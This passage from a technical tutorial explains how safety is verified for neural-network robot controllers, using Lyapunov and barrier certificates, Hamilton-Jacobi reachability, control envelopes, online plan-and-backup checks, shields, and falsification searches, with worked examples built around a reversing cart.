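for some κ between 0 and 1. They prove that every run that starts in S approaches x\*. For the reversing cart without disturbance, the rest point is 1 metre and V(d) = |d − 1| halves each second, so κ is 0.5.

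With the disturbance, the cart cannot settle exactly at 1 metre, because a step can take V to as much as 0.5V + 0.1. A theorem in the tutorial on α,β-CROWN covers this case. If each step adds at most ν to the decayed energy, every set V ≤ ρ with ρ ≥ ν/κ is invariant. Here ν/κ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a cart between 0.8 and 1.2 metres stays there. Runs that start outside that interval move towards it, because the amount by which V exceeds 0.2 at least halves each second.

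This V does not prove that the cart avoids the wall, because it measures only the cart's distance from its goal and not which side the cart is on. A start at 3 metres has V = 2, and the states with V at most 2 run from −1 to 3 metres, which includes the far side of the wall. A barrier proves that the cart avoids the wall, but not that it reaches the goal. Without disturbance, a cart parked at 3 metres has a valid barrier but never reaches the goal. A designer who wants the robot to arrive safely needs the properties of both V and a barrier.

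Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN take a box of states as input, but the set V < ρ usually has a curved boundary. The tutorial therefore encloses the set in a box and checks that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases as required and the next state is still in the box. The next state must stay in the box because the verifier has not checked any states outside it.

### A game between controller and disturbance

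Except for control barrier functions, each certificate above applies to one given controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers all controllers and computes the best margin that any of them could guarantee.

Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin of a state, usually its distance to the nearest failure, with failure at zero or below. Let V_k(x) be the largest margin that the controller can guarantee throughout the next k steps. With no steps left, V₀(x) = ℓ(x). With more steps left, the margin of a run is the smaller of the margin now and the smallest margin later. The controller picks the command u that makes the later part as large as possible, and the disturbance replies with the w that makes it as small as possible. After that exchange the same game continues with one step fewer, so

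$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses discrete-time recursions of this kind. In continuous time, *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) models the disturbance as a non-anticipative strategy, which can react to the commands so far but not to future ones. A controller that keeps the robot safe under the worst disturbance the model allows also keeps it safe under all the others, including real disturbances that aren't chosen to oppose the robot.

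If the cart may choose any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second, its best choice is to stand still. The push still moves it 0.1 metres closer to the wall each second, so V_k(d) = d − 0.1k. From 2 metres, the best guaranteed margin over ten seconds is 1 metre. The original neural network achieves only 0.25 metres, because it first drives up to the wall. For any start, V_k eventually falls below zero, so no controller can keep the cart safe forever without a reverse gear, and retraining the network would not have achieved this. If the cart can reverse at 0.1 metres per second or more, V_k(d) = d for every k, and every cart that has not yet hit the wall can avoid it.

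If V is positive at a state, some way of choosing commands keeps a run from that state out of the failure set against every allowed disturbance. If V is negative, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. These states form the backward reachable tube. Unlike the backward sets for a fixed neural network, this tube leaves out a state if some controller could still avoid failure from there.

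Consider a vehicle that approaches the wall at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, and an unknown slope can take away up to 1 of those 5. In the worst case it stops after v²/(2·4) metres, so without a time limit

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{8} .$$

When the vehicle is 1.5 metres from the obstacle and moving at 4 metres per second, it has not hit anything, and ℓ = d = 1.5. But V is −0.5, so a collision is already unavoidable on the worst slope. At the same speed but 3 metres away, V is 1, and full braking stops the vehicle with at least a metre to spare.

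For continuous motion, letting the time step shrink turns the recursion into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality,

$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,w)\Big\} = 0 ,$$

with V = ℓ at the final time. Either the current margin is the smallest of the run, so that V = ℓ, or V stays constant along the run that best play produces. The braking formula passes this test. While the vehicle moves, d falls at the rate v, which lowers V at the rate v. Braking at 4 metres per second squared changes −v²/8 at the rate +v, and the two cancel. The derivation also needs what *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) lists as standard regularity assumptions and the Isaacs condition, under which the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. The condition holds when command and disturbance enter the motion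 as separate terms, as they do for both vehicles here.

As the time limit grows, V often converges to a function that no longer depends on time. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) uses this function to build safety controllers. Wherever the function is positive, a controller can keep the robot safe forever, and the maximising command keeps it in such states. The function −V is thus a control barrier function for the largest possible safe set. Computing V on a grid is impractical beyond a few state variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it.

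### Training a neural certificate

The usual way to make a neural certificate is to alternate between a learner and a searcher. The learner trains a network to satisfy the certificate's conditions at sampled states. The searcher then looks for states that violate a condition, typically by following the gradient of the violation from many random starting points. It adds any it finds to the training data, and the learner continues. When the searcher finds no violating states, a verifier tries to prove that none exist anywhere in the region. If the verifier finds one, training resumes.

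This loop may never end. Suppose the learner proposes that the reversing cart stays at least 0.9 metres from the wall, and the searcher finds that a cart at 0.9 can move to 0.85. If the learner extends the set only as far as each new state, its next proposals are 0.85, 0.825, 0.8125 and so on. These approach 0.8 but never reach it, and every one fails. If the learner instead adds a small margin and proposes 0.79, the proposal passes at once.

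In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to nine control tasks with two to six state variables. They fixed the controller for each task beforehand, using a linear controller in eight tasks and a trained network for the ninth, a robot dog. They did not include disturbances. For each state, their value network learns the worst constraint value along the trajectory that starts there.

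No trained network solves the value equation exactly, so Yang and colleagues instead verify two weaker properties that are enough for safety. Every state that the network classifies as safe must satisfy the constraint, and the network must also classify the next state as safe.

They first train the value network on random states. To make the training converge, they discount later steps, which also makes the safe set too large. They then search for violating states in batches of 1,000. An ordinary gradient search tends to get stuck at the edge of the supposed safe set, so theirs continues along the edge, where the violations lie. Finally, they run an exact solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which represents each neuron's on or off state as a 0-or-1 variable. The solver either finds another violation or proves that there is none.

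Training on violating states tends to shrink the safe set, and in some of Yang and colleagues' experiments the set became empty. An empty set satisfies both properties but is useless. To counter this, they add states that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step, which keeps the set invariant. They also train the network to activate the same neurons for neighbouring states, so the solver has fewer cases to check.

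All value networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and all experiments ran on a desktop processor with eight cores.

| Task | State variables | Search and retraining (s) | Final proof (s) | Share of safe states recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 28.5 | 0.5 | 0.940 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31.4 | 3.9 | 0.962 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175.0 | 11.6 | 0.911 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 184.7 | 1.4 | 0.750 |
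| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | 55.3 | 2.9 | 0.906 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 83.3 | 171.5 | 0.404 |
| Point mass | 4 | 321.7 | 48.2 | 0.594 |
| Robot dog | 5 | 333.7 | 311.9 | 0.872 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 853.8 | 5.5 | 0.403 |

To get the last column, Yang and colleagues simulated 100 steps from random states and measured what share of the states with safe runs lay in the verified set. For the arm and the cart with a pole, the proof covers only about 40 per cent of these states. The rest may also be safe, but their safety is unproven.

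The arm has the most state variables, yet its final proof took only 5.5 seconds, probably because its equations of motion are linear. However, the solver had to run 15 times before it found no violation. In six tasks the motion is nonlinear, and Yang and colleagues replaced the equations with a second trained network that the solver could handle. If nonlinear constraints are also counted, seven of the nine proofs apply to a fitted approximation of the task. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and leave exact verification of the original equations to future work.

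Later papers address some of the questions this study leaves open. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on the same pipeline and searches for violating states in a more global and structured way. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes disturbances in the conditions and presents simulations of six systems.

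### Control envelopes

For some machines, engineers already know which commands are safe. They can write this knowledge down as a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are permitted in each state but not which of them to use. They can then prove the rule safe once, by hand or with a theorem prover, and check separately that a neural network outputs only permitted commands.

For the reversing cart, let the envelope permit any speed u of at most d − 0.9. If the distance d is at least 0.8 metres, the next distance is at least d − (d − 0.9) − 0.1 = 0.8, so every controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. This proof doesn't involve the network, which only has to be checked against the envelope. Its output, 0.5(d − 1), is at most d − 0.9 whenever d is at least 0.8, so it passes. The original network, which cannot reverse, fails the check exactly for distances from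 0.8 up to but not including 0.9, because the envelope requires a negative speed there and the network outputs zero.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed this approach for continuous motion. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about programs that contain differential equations. A safety claim in it has the form

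$$\text{Start} \rightarrow \big[(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*\big]\ \text{Safe},$$

which means that from any allowed start, Safe holds after any number of rounds of control followed by motion. In their running example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only under certain conditions. The theorem prover KeYmaera X establishes the claim with the help of an invariant.

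Another tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into an arithmetic formula that defines which commands are allowed in each state. A network verifier then searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's command violates the formula. If none exists, the safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit. The verifier doesn't need to simulate the car because the theorem prover's proof already covers its motion.

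Such formulas are rarely linear, but the efficient network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Braking distance, for instance, depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curved conditions with linear pieces and pass the resulting problems to an existing verifier. In their aircraft study, grouping the conditions by input region left about 19,000 such problems, while naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion. This approach catches every real violation but may also report false ones. Each reported violation lies in a region where the ReLU network is exactly linear, so a solver can check the original formula there with only a few variables. The method therefore either proves that the network stays within the envelope or maps every region where it does not.

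The aircraft study examined neural networks that produce climb and descend advice for pilots in a collision-avoidance system. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues reused a published envelope and considered intruders in level flight, at relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. They checked eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, and proved the "do not climb" and "do not descend" cases safe in about 20 minutes each. In each of the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice, which took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one example, after earlier advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network's new advice is to descend at that rate, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

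The two positive results are narrow. They leave out the "clear of conflict" advice, and a partial search with intruders not in level flight found violations in those two cases as well. The negative results are arguably more useful to an engineer, since a complete list of bad regions shows where to retrain or install a fallback. In another experiment, on steering an airship in wind, a controller that performed very well on average was unsafe in large parts of its input range because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

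A robot can violate an envelope without ever colliding. If the reversing cart used the gentler speed 0.4(d − 1), it would violate the envelope at 0.8 metres, where it would back away at 0.08 metres per second instead of the required 0.1. But it would never get closer than 0.75 metres, and a different envelope would prove it safe. The method therefore requires someone to find a good envelope, and the literature may not have one to reuse for a robot hand or a walking robot.

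### Is a learned certificate just another unverified network?

A neural certificate is a second trained network, so until it is verified, it is open to the same doubts as the network it is meant to check. *ConDR* (2026) describes how a network trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation matches the true value function only when its error is zero everywhere. Where the error makes the learned value too high, the network classifies unsafe states as safe. Yang and colleagues found an example when they rebuilt a value network using an earlier method, which had supplied the safety filter for a real robot dog. The unverified network classified a starting state as safe, although the run from that state violated the constraint. Their verified network classified every state on the same run as unsafe.

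A certificate is much easier to check than the behaviour it certifies, because its conditions involve only a state and its successor. A reachability proof over twelve steps has to follow the controller through all twelve, and a step-by-step proof for unlimited time would never finish. In the tasks with fitted dynamics, the solver evaluates the value network twice and the model of the motion once, which makes roughly 190 hidden neurons however long the robot runs. By induction, a proof that covers any single step extends to unlimited time.

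A certificate's validity also does not depend on where it came from. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026), a trained language model proposes barrier functions. Searching for a barrier and its proof together is a hard non-convex problem, but finding the proof for a given barrier is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. A bad suggestion fails this test, so it wastes some time but cannot make an unsafe system pass.

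This reply applies only to certificates that have passed a complete check. Checking a certificate on sampled states leaves the same gaps as testing the cart from three distances. Even checking a single step can be slow. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small value network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours, which is why they trained theirs to have fewer linear pieces. The proof also depends on the checker being correct. Mitsch points out that closed-loop verification tools contain a large amount of code whose errors could invalidate a proof. Numerical solvers like those Yang and colleagues used also satisfy their constraints only up to a small tolerance.

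## Checking a plan and its backup before the robot moves

Teuber and colleagues checked in advance whether a network's commands stay inside a safe envelope for every state in a range. This requires analysing the network itself, which can take hours. A robot can instead check only the motion it is about to make, and keep a backup plan in case the next check fails. The backup plan is an already checked manoeuvre that brings the robot to a safe state, for example by braking to a standstill.

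The check applies to the planned motion, so the computation it needs does not depend on the size of the network that proposed the plan. That network can even be a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for separating safety checks from the AI in this way, with safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right".

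### A new plan needs a new backup

The robot works in short cycles. In each cycle, it executes a motion that has already passed a safety check while its planner proposes a motion for the next cycle. A safety program adds a backup that would take the robot from the end of the proposed motion to a safe state, then checks the two together. If no person or obstacle can get in the way before the robot reaches that state, the robot adopts both. If the check fails or does not finish in time, the robot follows the backup it already has.

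The argument for lasting safety is an induction on the claim that, at the start of every cycle, the robot has a checked backup that begins in its current state. The claim is true at switch-on if the robot is standing still in a safe place, because its backup is to stay there. Suppose it is true at the start of some cycle. If the new proposal passes, the robot executes it and arrives where the new backup begins. If the proposal fails, the robot executes the first part of the old backup, and the rest is still valid. The claim therefore holds at the start of the next cycle, and the robot has made only checked motions in between.

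The argument would not work if plans simply ended after a few seconds. As Pek and Althoff point out, a collision may be unavoidable directly after the planning horizon, so the vehicle must be in a safe set of states by then. The argument also depends on several premises:

- The robot starts in a safe state.
- The prediction includes everything that people and objects could do until the robot reaches its next safe state, and allows for errors in measuring where they are now.
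- The robot follows its plan to within an error that the check includes.
- The final state stays safe without a further plan.
- The sensors, the brakes and the computer that runs the check all work.

A person who runs faster than the prediction allows violates the second premise, and an oily floor may violate the third.

### How much distance a stop requires

Consider a robot that drives at 1 metre per second, decides every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it continues for one more cycle, it covers 0.1 metres in that cycle and 0.25 metres while braking. It therefore needs 0.35 metres and 0.6 seconds to stop. A person who approaches at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time, so the check requires a separation of 1.31 metres. With v for the robot's speed, τ for the cycle time, a for the braking and v_h for the person's speed, the required separation is

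$$S = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right).$$

If the person is 1.5 metres away, the check passes and the robot drives on for one cycle. The gap is then 1.24 metres, which is too small for another cycle, so the next plan fails the check and the robot brakes. It stops half a second later, with the person 0.19 metres away. If the person keeps walking, they touch the stationary robot about a tenth of a second after that.

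This calculation assumes that the check takes no time. If it takes a full cycle, the measured position is 0.1 seconds older when the robot acts on it. The gap can shrink by another 0.26 metres in that time, which raises the required separation to 1.57 metres. At 250 checks per second, the two delays together add about 2 centimetres to the 1.05 metres that braking alone requires.

### Online verification in traffic

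In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff verify each planned trajectory during the drive. They say self-driving cars meet too many different situations to verify in advance, even if similar ones are grouped. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan had already shown in test drives that verifying plans during the drive is feasible. Their method computes the space the automated car could occupy and the space other road users could occupy, and accepts a plan if the two never overlap.

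Pek, Manzinger and colleagues developed the approach for arbitrary urban traffic in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Their goal is "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. For each proposed trajectory, the safety layer first predicts every position that other road users could legally reach. It then looks for a fallback trajectory that avoids all these positions and ends in a set of states where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

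Such a state does not have to be a standstill. If a car follows another at the same speed and with equally good brakes, it can always stop in time provided the gap covers the distance it travels before its own brakes act. At 15 metres per second and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, this gap is 4.5 metres. (The calculation assumes that the car in front can stop only by braking, and not by hitting something.)

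Pek and colleagues tested the layer on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. With the layer, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. Althoff says in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance and that the car stopped safely in emergencies. Pek and Althoff also ran fail-safe planning in real time on a BMW 7-series test car. The guarantee does not cover an accident that another driver causes by breaking a traffic rule, such as running a red light, unless the prediction includes that violation.

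### Shielding a robot arm while it learns

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try some unsafe actions. A shield is a program between the controller and the robot that lets only safe actions through. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of shield. A shield can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, change it to the nearest safe action, or restrict the controller to safe actions from the start.

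For a finite model, a program can construct the shield from the specification by solving a game between the robot and its surroundings. The program removes every state in which some move by the surroundings leads to a failure whatever the robot does, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. The shield then permits only actions that keep the robot in the remaining states. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) uses a more expressive form of this synthesis for a four-legged robot that takes commands from a language model.

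Thumm and Althoff's shield replaces unsafe actions. Their robot is a six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person repeatedly performs a task. The learning controller outputs intermediate target positions for the joints, for example five times a second. The shield runs much faster, for example 250 times a second, so it can react to the person while an action is still under way.

For each target, a planner computes an intended trajectory with gentle accelerations. The backup slows the arm to a stop along the same path and may use the full acceleration the joints allow. The shield then encloses every link of the arm and every relevant part of the person's body in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. These capsules contain all positions that the arm or the person could occupy until the arm stops. If no arm capsule meets a human capsule, the arm may carry out the next step of the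 intended trajectory.

Thumm and Althoff's design for the shield assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, in line with an industrial safety standard. At that speed, the mobile robot in the worked case would need 1.55 metres of separation instead of 1.31. They also assume that measurement errors have a known limit and that the arm follows its trajectory exactly, though they point to an extension that allows for deviations.

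The arm was tested in simulation with recorded human movements. The shield improved learning significantly, because collisions no longer ended training runs early. It guarantees that the arm will have stopped completely before any collision with a person. A person can still walk into the stationary arm, and the guarantee does not cover how well the arm performs its task.

### Changing a command as little as possible

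Replacing an action with a stop can be a much larger change than safety requires. A filter based on a control barrier function instead looks for the safe command closest to the proposed one. With û for the proposal and h for the barrier function, as in the previous section, the filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u-\hat u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x).$$

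If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, the condition has the form a·u ≥ b, and the solution is

$$u^* = \hat u + \frac{\max(0,\ b-a\cdot\hat u)}{\|a\|^2}\,a .$$

A safe proposal passes through unchanged. An unsafe one moves straight to the edge of the permitted commands.

The reversing cart needs only a one-second version of this filter. Its safe set is all distances d of at least 0.8 metres, so h = d − 0.8. Suppose the network proposes 1 metre per second at a distance of 1.5 metres. If the filter lets the cart use up all of h in one second, even with the worst push, it lowers the speed to 0.6 metres per second. If the cart may use up only half of h, the speed limit is 0.5(d − 1), and the filter lowers the speed to 0.25. Both settings keep the cart safe forever, but the second slows it down earlier. At 1.5 metres, both leave a proposal of 0.2 unchanged.

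The filter needs an h that describes a set the robot can always stay in. All the states from which a backup plan works form such a set, so no separate search is needed. For the braking vehicle in the previous section, these are the states in which d − v²/8 is positive, the same set that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation gives.

A controller trained without the filter may keep proposing commands that the filter has to change, which can make the robot overly cautious. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025), from Aaron Ames's group at Caltech, therefore applies the filter during training and also rewards safer actions. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at runtime. But running without the filter gives up its guarantee, so the trained network is again an unverified controller that has done well in tests.

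Sometimes no command satisfies all conditions. A robot between two people may have to move left to avoid one and right to avoid the other. In *Rethinking Robot Safety*, Chen (2026) proposes an algorithm for such conflicts and tests it on a real humanoid in cluttered surroundings. Thumm and Althoff point out a related problem, which is that an earlier filter for robot arms is formally correct only if its optimiser finds an exact solution in the time available.

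### Planning with reachable sets

A planner that doesn't account for the check may keep proposing plans that fail it, so several groups build reachable sets into the planner. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) does this for drones flying among obstacles whose movements are not known in advance. It assumes a top speed for the obstacles and enlarges each one by the distance it could have moved by a given time. An obstacle with a top speed of 1 metre per second grows by half a metre for the first half-second of the flight and by 3 metres for the sixth half-second. Older planners often used the 3 metres for the whole flight, which blocks space that the drone could have crossed safely early on.

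The drone succeeded in every run of the forest and moving-obstacle benchmarks. On real hardware it completed six safe flights among fixed obstacles and twelve among moving ones, and replanning typically took 18 to 36 milliseconds. The theorem requires limits on the obstacles' top speed and sizes, on the error in estimating their positions and on the drone's tracking error, although Kondo says in *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free* (Zewe, 2026) that the planner needs only the top speed.

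It also covers only one planning horizon at a time. Kondo and colleagues do not establish whether a new safe plan will always exist. If replanning fails, the drone follows its previous trajectory to the end and then hovers. A moving obstacle can still hit a hovering drone, so hovering does not count as a safe final state in the induction argument.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) aims to speed up the reachability calculation itself. Its tool combines Taylor models for the physical motion with linear bounds for neural networks. Ordinary Taylor models have a varying number of terms, but graphics processors work best on arrays of fixed size. Shen and Chou therefore keep only a constant, a linear part, optionally a limited quadratic part, and an error interval. For n state variables, storage grows as n² instead of the n³ needed for a full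 quadratic part. A graphics processor can then compute the reachable sets of many candidate plans in parallel.

The calculation is also differentiable, so the planner can compute how a small change in each command moves the edge of the set. Suppose the cart is at 1.5 metres and a plan sets its speed to 0.8 metres per second for one second and 0.7 for the next. With the worst push, it ends at 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.2 metres, behind the wall. The derivative of this final position with respect to each speed is −1, so the two speeds must fall by more than 0.2 metres per second in total to keep the cart in front of the wall.

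Shen and Chou's planner samples many command sequences, scores each on task progress with a penalty on its reachable set, and uses the derivatives of the score to improve the sequences. The robot then executes the beginning of the chosen plan and plans again. Shen and Chou also use the tool in training, where penalizing large reachable sets makes the networks' behaviour easier to bound. They tested their methods on tasks that include pushing a T-shaped object with a real robot and flying a quadrotor, and on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

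These sets are sound for the model and the assumed disturbances, up to the end of the plan. A penalty makes unsafe plans less likely to be chosen but doesn't rule them out, so the lasting guarantee still requires the robot to check the chosen plan and a backup before it moves.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

A robot arm becomes safe when its motors brake and hold, but a two-legged robot may fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting a humanoid's power could be more dangerous than the hazard that triggered the stop. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

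Even with working motors, a robot in mid-stride cannot freeze. A common simplified model treats the walker as a mass at a constant height z, with its foot at position p. With g for gravity, the horizontal position x of the mass follows

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{z}\,(x-p).$$

The mass comes to rest above the foot only if the foot lands at p = x + v√(z/g), where x is the mass's horizontal position, v is its speed, z is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 metre per second and a height of 1 metre, the foot has to land 0.32 metres ahead of the mass. A robot of that height that can reach only 0.6 metres ahead cannot stop in one step from more than about 1.9 metres per second. A backup plan for a walking robot is therefore a series of steps that needs free floor, a good grip and working legs.

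Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 moves aside or stands still when people are at a distance, and it can sit down when someone comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Sitting is closer to a safe final state than standing, but the robot needs time to sit down. Neura Robotics' founder told Mint that the company's 4NE1 tries to regain its balance after a fault and collapses onto itself if it cannot. *Humanoid Robots Make Confident Strides Toward Walking Stability* (Morris, 2026) reports that a new control framework at Georgia Tech improved a humanoid's ability to regain its balance by 81 per cent. This is a large practical gain, but the induction argument requires a backup that works in every case the assumptions allow.

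Without one, people have to stay outside the area where the robot could fall. The *POSITRON Whitepaper*, from the safety technology vendor Synapticon, adds this fall zone to the usual formula for separation distances. For a robot 1.8 metres tall, this increases the distance in the worked case from 1.31 metres to 3.11 metres, which would rule out most side-by-side work. According to Mint, an international expert panel is working on a standard for robots that can lose their balance and expects to publish it by mid-2028.

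### When caution stops the robot

A cautious prediction of where people might go can leave the robot no room to move. A person who may walk in any direction at 1.6 metres per second can be anywhere within 8 metres after five seconds. If a robot had to keep a five-second plan clear of that area, it could not move in most rooms. A trajectory-verification project at TUM therefore checks only the first part of a long plan, followed by the backup that stops the robot. The prediction then only has to cover the time until the robot stops. In the worked example, this is 0.6 seconds, in which a person could walk 0.96 metres.

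Driving slowly also helps. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot in the worked case needs a separation of only 0.35 metres. But however slowly it drives, it needs more than 0.16 metres, because the person can cover that distance in one cycle. In a dense crowd, it therefore has to stand still. Narrower assumptions about how people behave, such as that they obey traffic rules, would give the robot more room to move, but the guarantee would then depend on those assumptions.

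Correcting commands can also avoid some unnecessary stops. Hitachi has developed a barrier-function filter for industrial robots and vehicles, with a separate emergency stop in case a correction is not enough. In a simulation of automated vehicles among people, it reduced excessive stops by 89 per cent compared with a conventional emergency-stop system, according to Mynavi News' *日立、フィジカルAIの「止めすぎ」を防ぐ技術開発 過度な停止を89％削減* (2026). The figure is Hitachi's own, and the reduction in a real factory will depend on how often people get close to the machines.

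The induction argument proves that the robot stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can both follow their backups correctly, stop, and wait for each other indefinitely.

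## Failure searches and failure rates from samples and logs

Proofs and checked backups need a model whose behaviour a program can bound. For many robots, engineers have only a simulator, which produces one run at a time, or the logs of an earlier controller. They can search simulated runs to show that a failure is possible, sample runs at random to bound the failure rate, and use one controller's logs to help estimate how often another would fail.

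### Searching for a failing run

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a specification, which means a run with a negative temporal-logic margin ρ. With x₀ for the start and w for the sequence of disturbances, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{x_0,\,w}\ \rho(x_0, w)$$

and can stop as soon as it finds a negative value.

In one example, the original cart, which cannot reverse, starts at 2 metres and has a limit of 13 seconds. Without disturbance, the margin is about 1 metre. The search first changes the last disturbance to −0.1, which lowers the margin to 0.9 metres, and then also changes the one before it, which lowers the margin to 0.8. Each further change lowers the margin again, and the twelfth change overall causes a collision. This search needs 13 simulations, whereas random disturbances would almost never cause a collision within the 13-second limit.

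*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car with an automatic gearbox as its main example. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search varies seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so the margin is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, so the margin is about −0.2 and the requirement is violated.

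Most falsification tools treat this as a purely numerical problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead let a language model propose each input. The model receives the names of the signals, the earlier inputs with their margins, and the output values at the moment that determined the margin. When a smaller model was given only numbered inputs, the search took 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. Adding the rule and words such as "throttle" and "speed" to the prompt reduced the average to 1.4 simulations, and every attempt succeeded.

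### When a search finds nothing

The table shows how many of ten attempts found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those attempts needed. The language model, GPT-5 mini, was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, while the other methods could use up to 1,500.

| Rule | Language model | Best tool in a 2025 competition | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed limit | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
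| One of the rules on gear changes | 0 | 10 (2.4) | 3 (932) |
| A neural network controller | 1 (97) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| A rule for cars that follow each other | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |

Random sampling missed the speed violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, although full throttle is enough to cause it. The language model did worse than random sampling on the neural network controller and found no violations of the gear rule. Gears take only whole values, so small changes to the input often leave the margin unchanged and don't indicate which inputs to try next.

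An unsuccessful search therefore does not prove that a system is safe. The smallest margin it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, which may be negative even if that bound is positive. In the cart network with the narrow spike at 2.25 metres, the margin without disturbance falls smoothly as the start moves from 3 metres towards 2, except inside the spike. A search that follows the decreasing margin will usually miss the spike, end at 2 metres and wrongly report that the cart stays a metre from the wall.

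Reachability analysis can reduce the number of runs left to search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this to control programs that choose between several branches at every step, which gives up to k^H possible sequences for k branches and H steps. The tool bounds the margin for whole groups of sequences, discards every group whose lower bound is positive, and sends only the undecided groups to a falsification program. On an engine controller with ten steps, it was the only one of four methods to find the violations that require a long sequence of decisions. The falsification program on its own found none of them within three hours.

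Tsujio and colleagues also used the tool to repair a faulty engine controller. The tool found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer added a safety mode, and about a minute later the tool found a new violation in the switch to that mode. For the third version, the analysis took 17 minutes and the search found no violation. This result is a proof only for the groups that the reachability analysis cleared, given its bound on the error of the learned engine model. For any sequences left to the search, it shows only that the search didn't find a violation. Tsujio and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete", where "sound" means that any violation it reports is real.

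### Why a search's hit rate is not a failure rate

A search targets dangerous cases, so its failure rate can be far higher than the rate in use. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models on picking up objects in a simulator. Its search method trains a classifier on the scenes tested so far and favours new scenes that the classifier predicts will lead to failure. GR00T-N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, failed in 35.6 per cent of randomly drawn scenes and in 65.3 per cent of the scenes from the best search. Only the choice of scenes differed between the two tests, although the paper describes the result as a drop in the model's success rate from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent. The higher failure rate is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing search methods, but not for predicting how often the robot will fail in use.

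*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap. In the study, a simulated surgical robot withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. One controller failed in 3.39 per cent of random tests and in 89.49 per cent of the tests that a genetic search produced.

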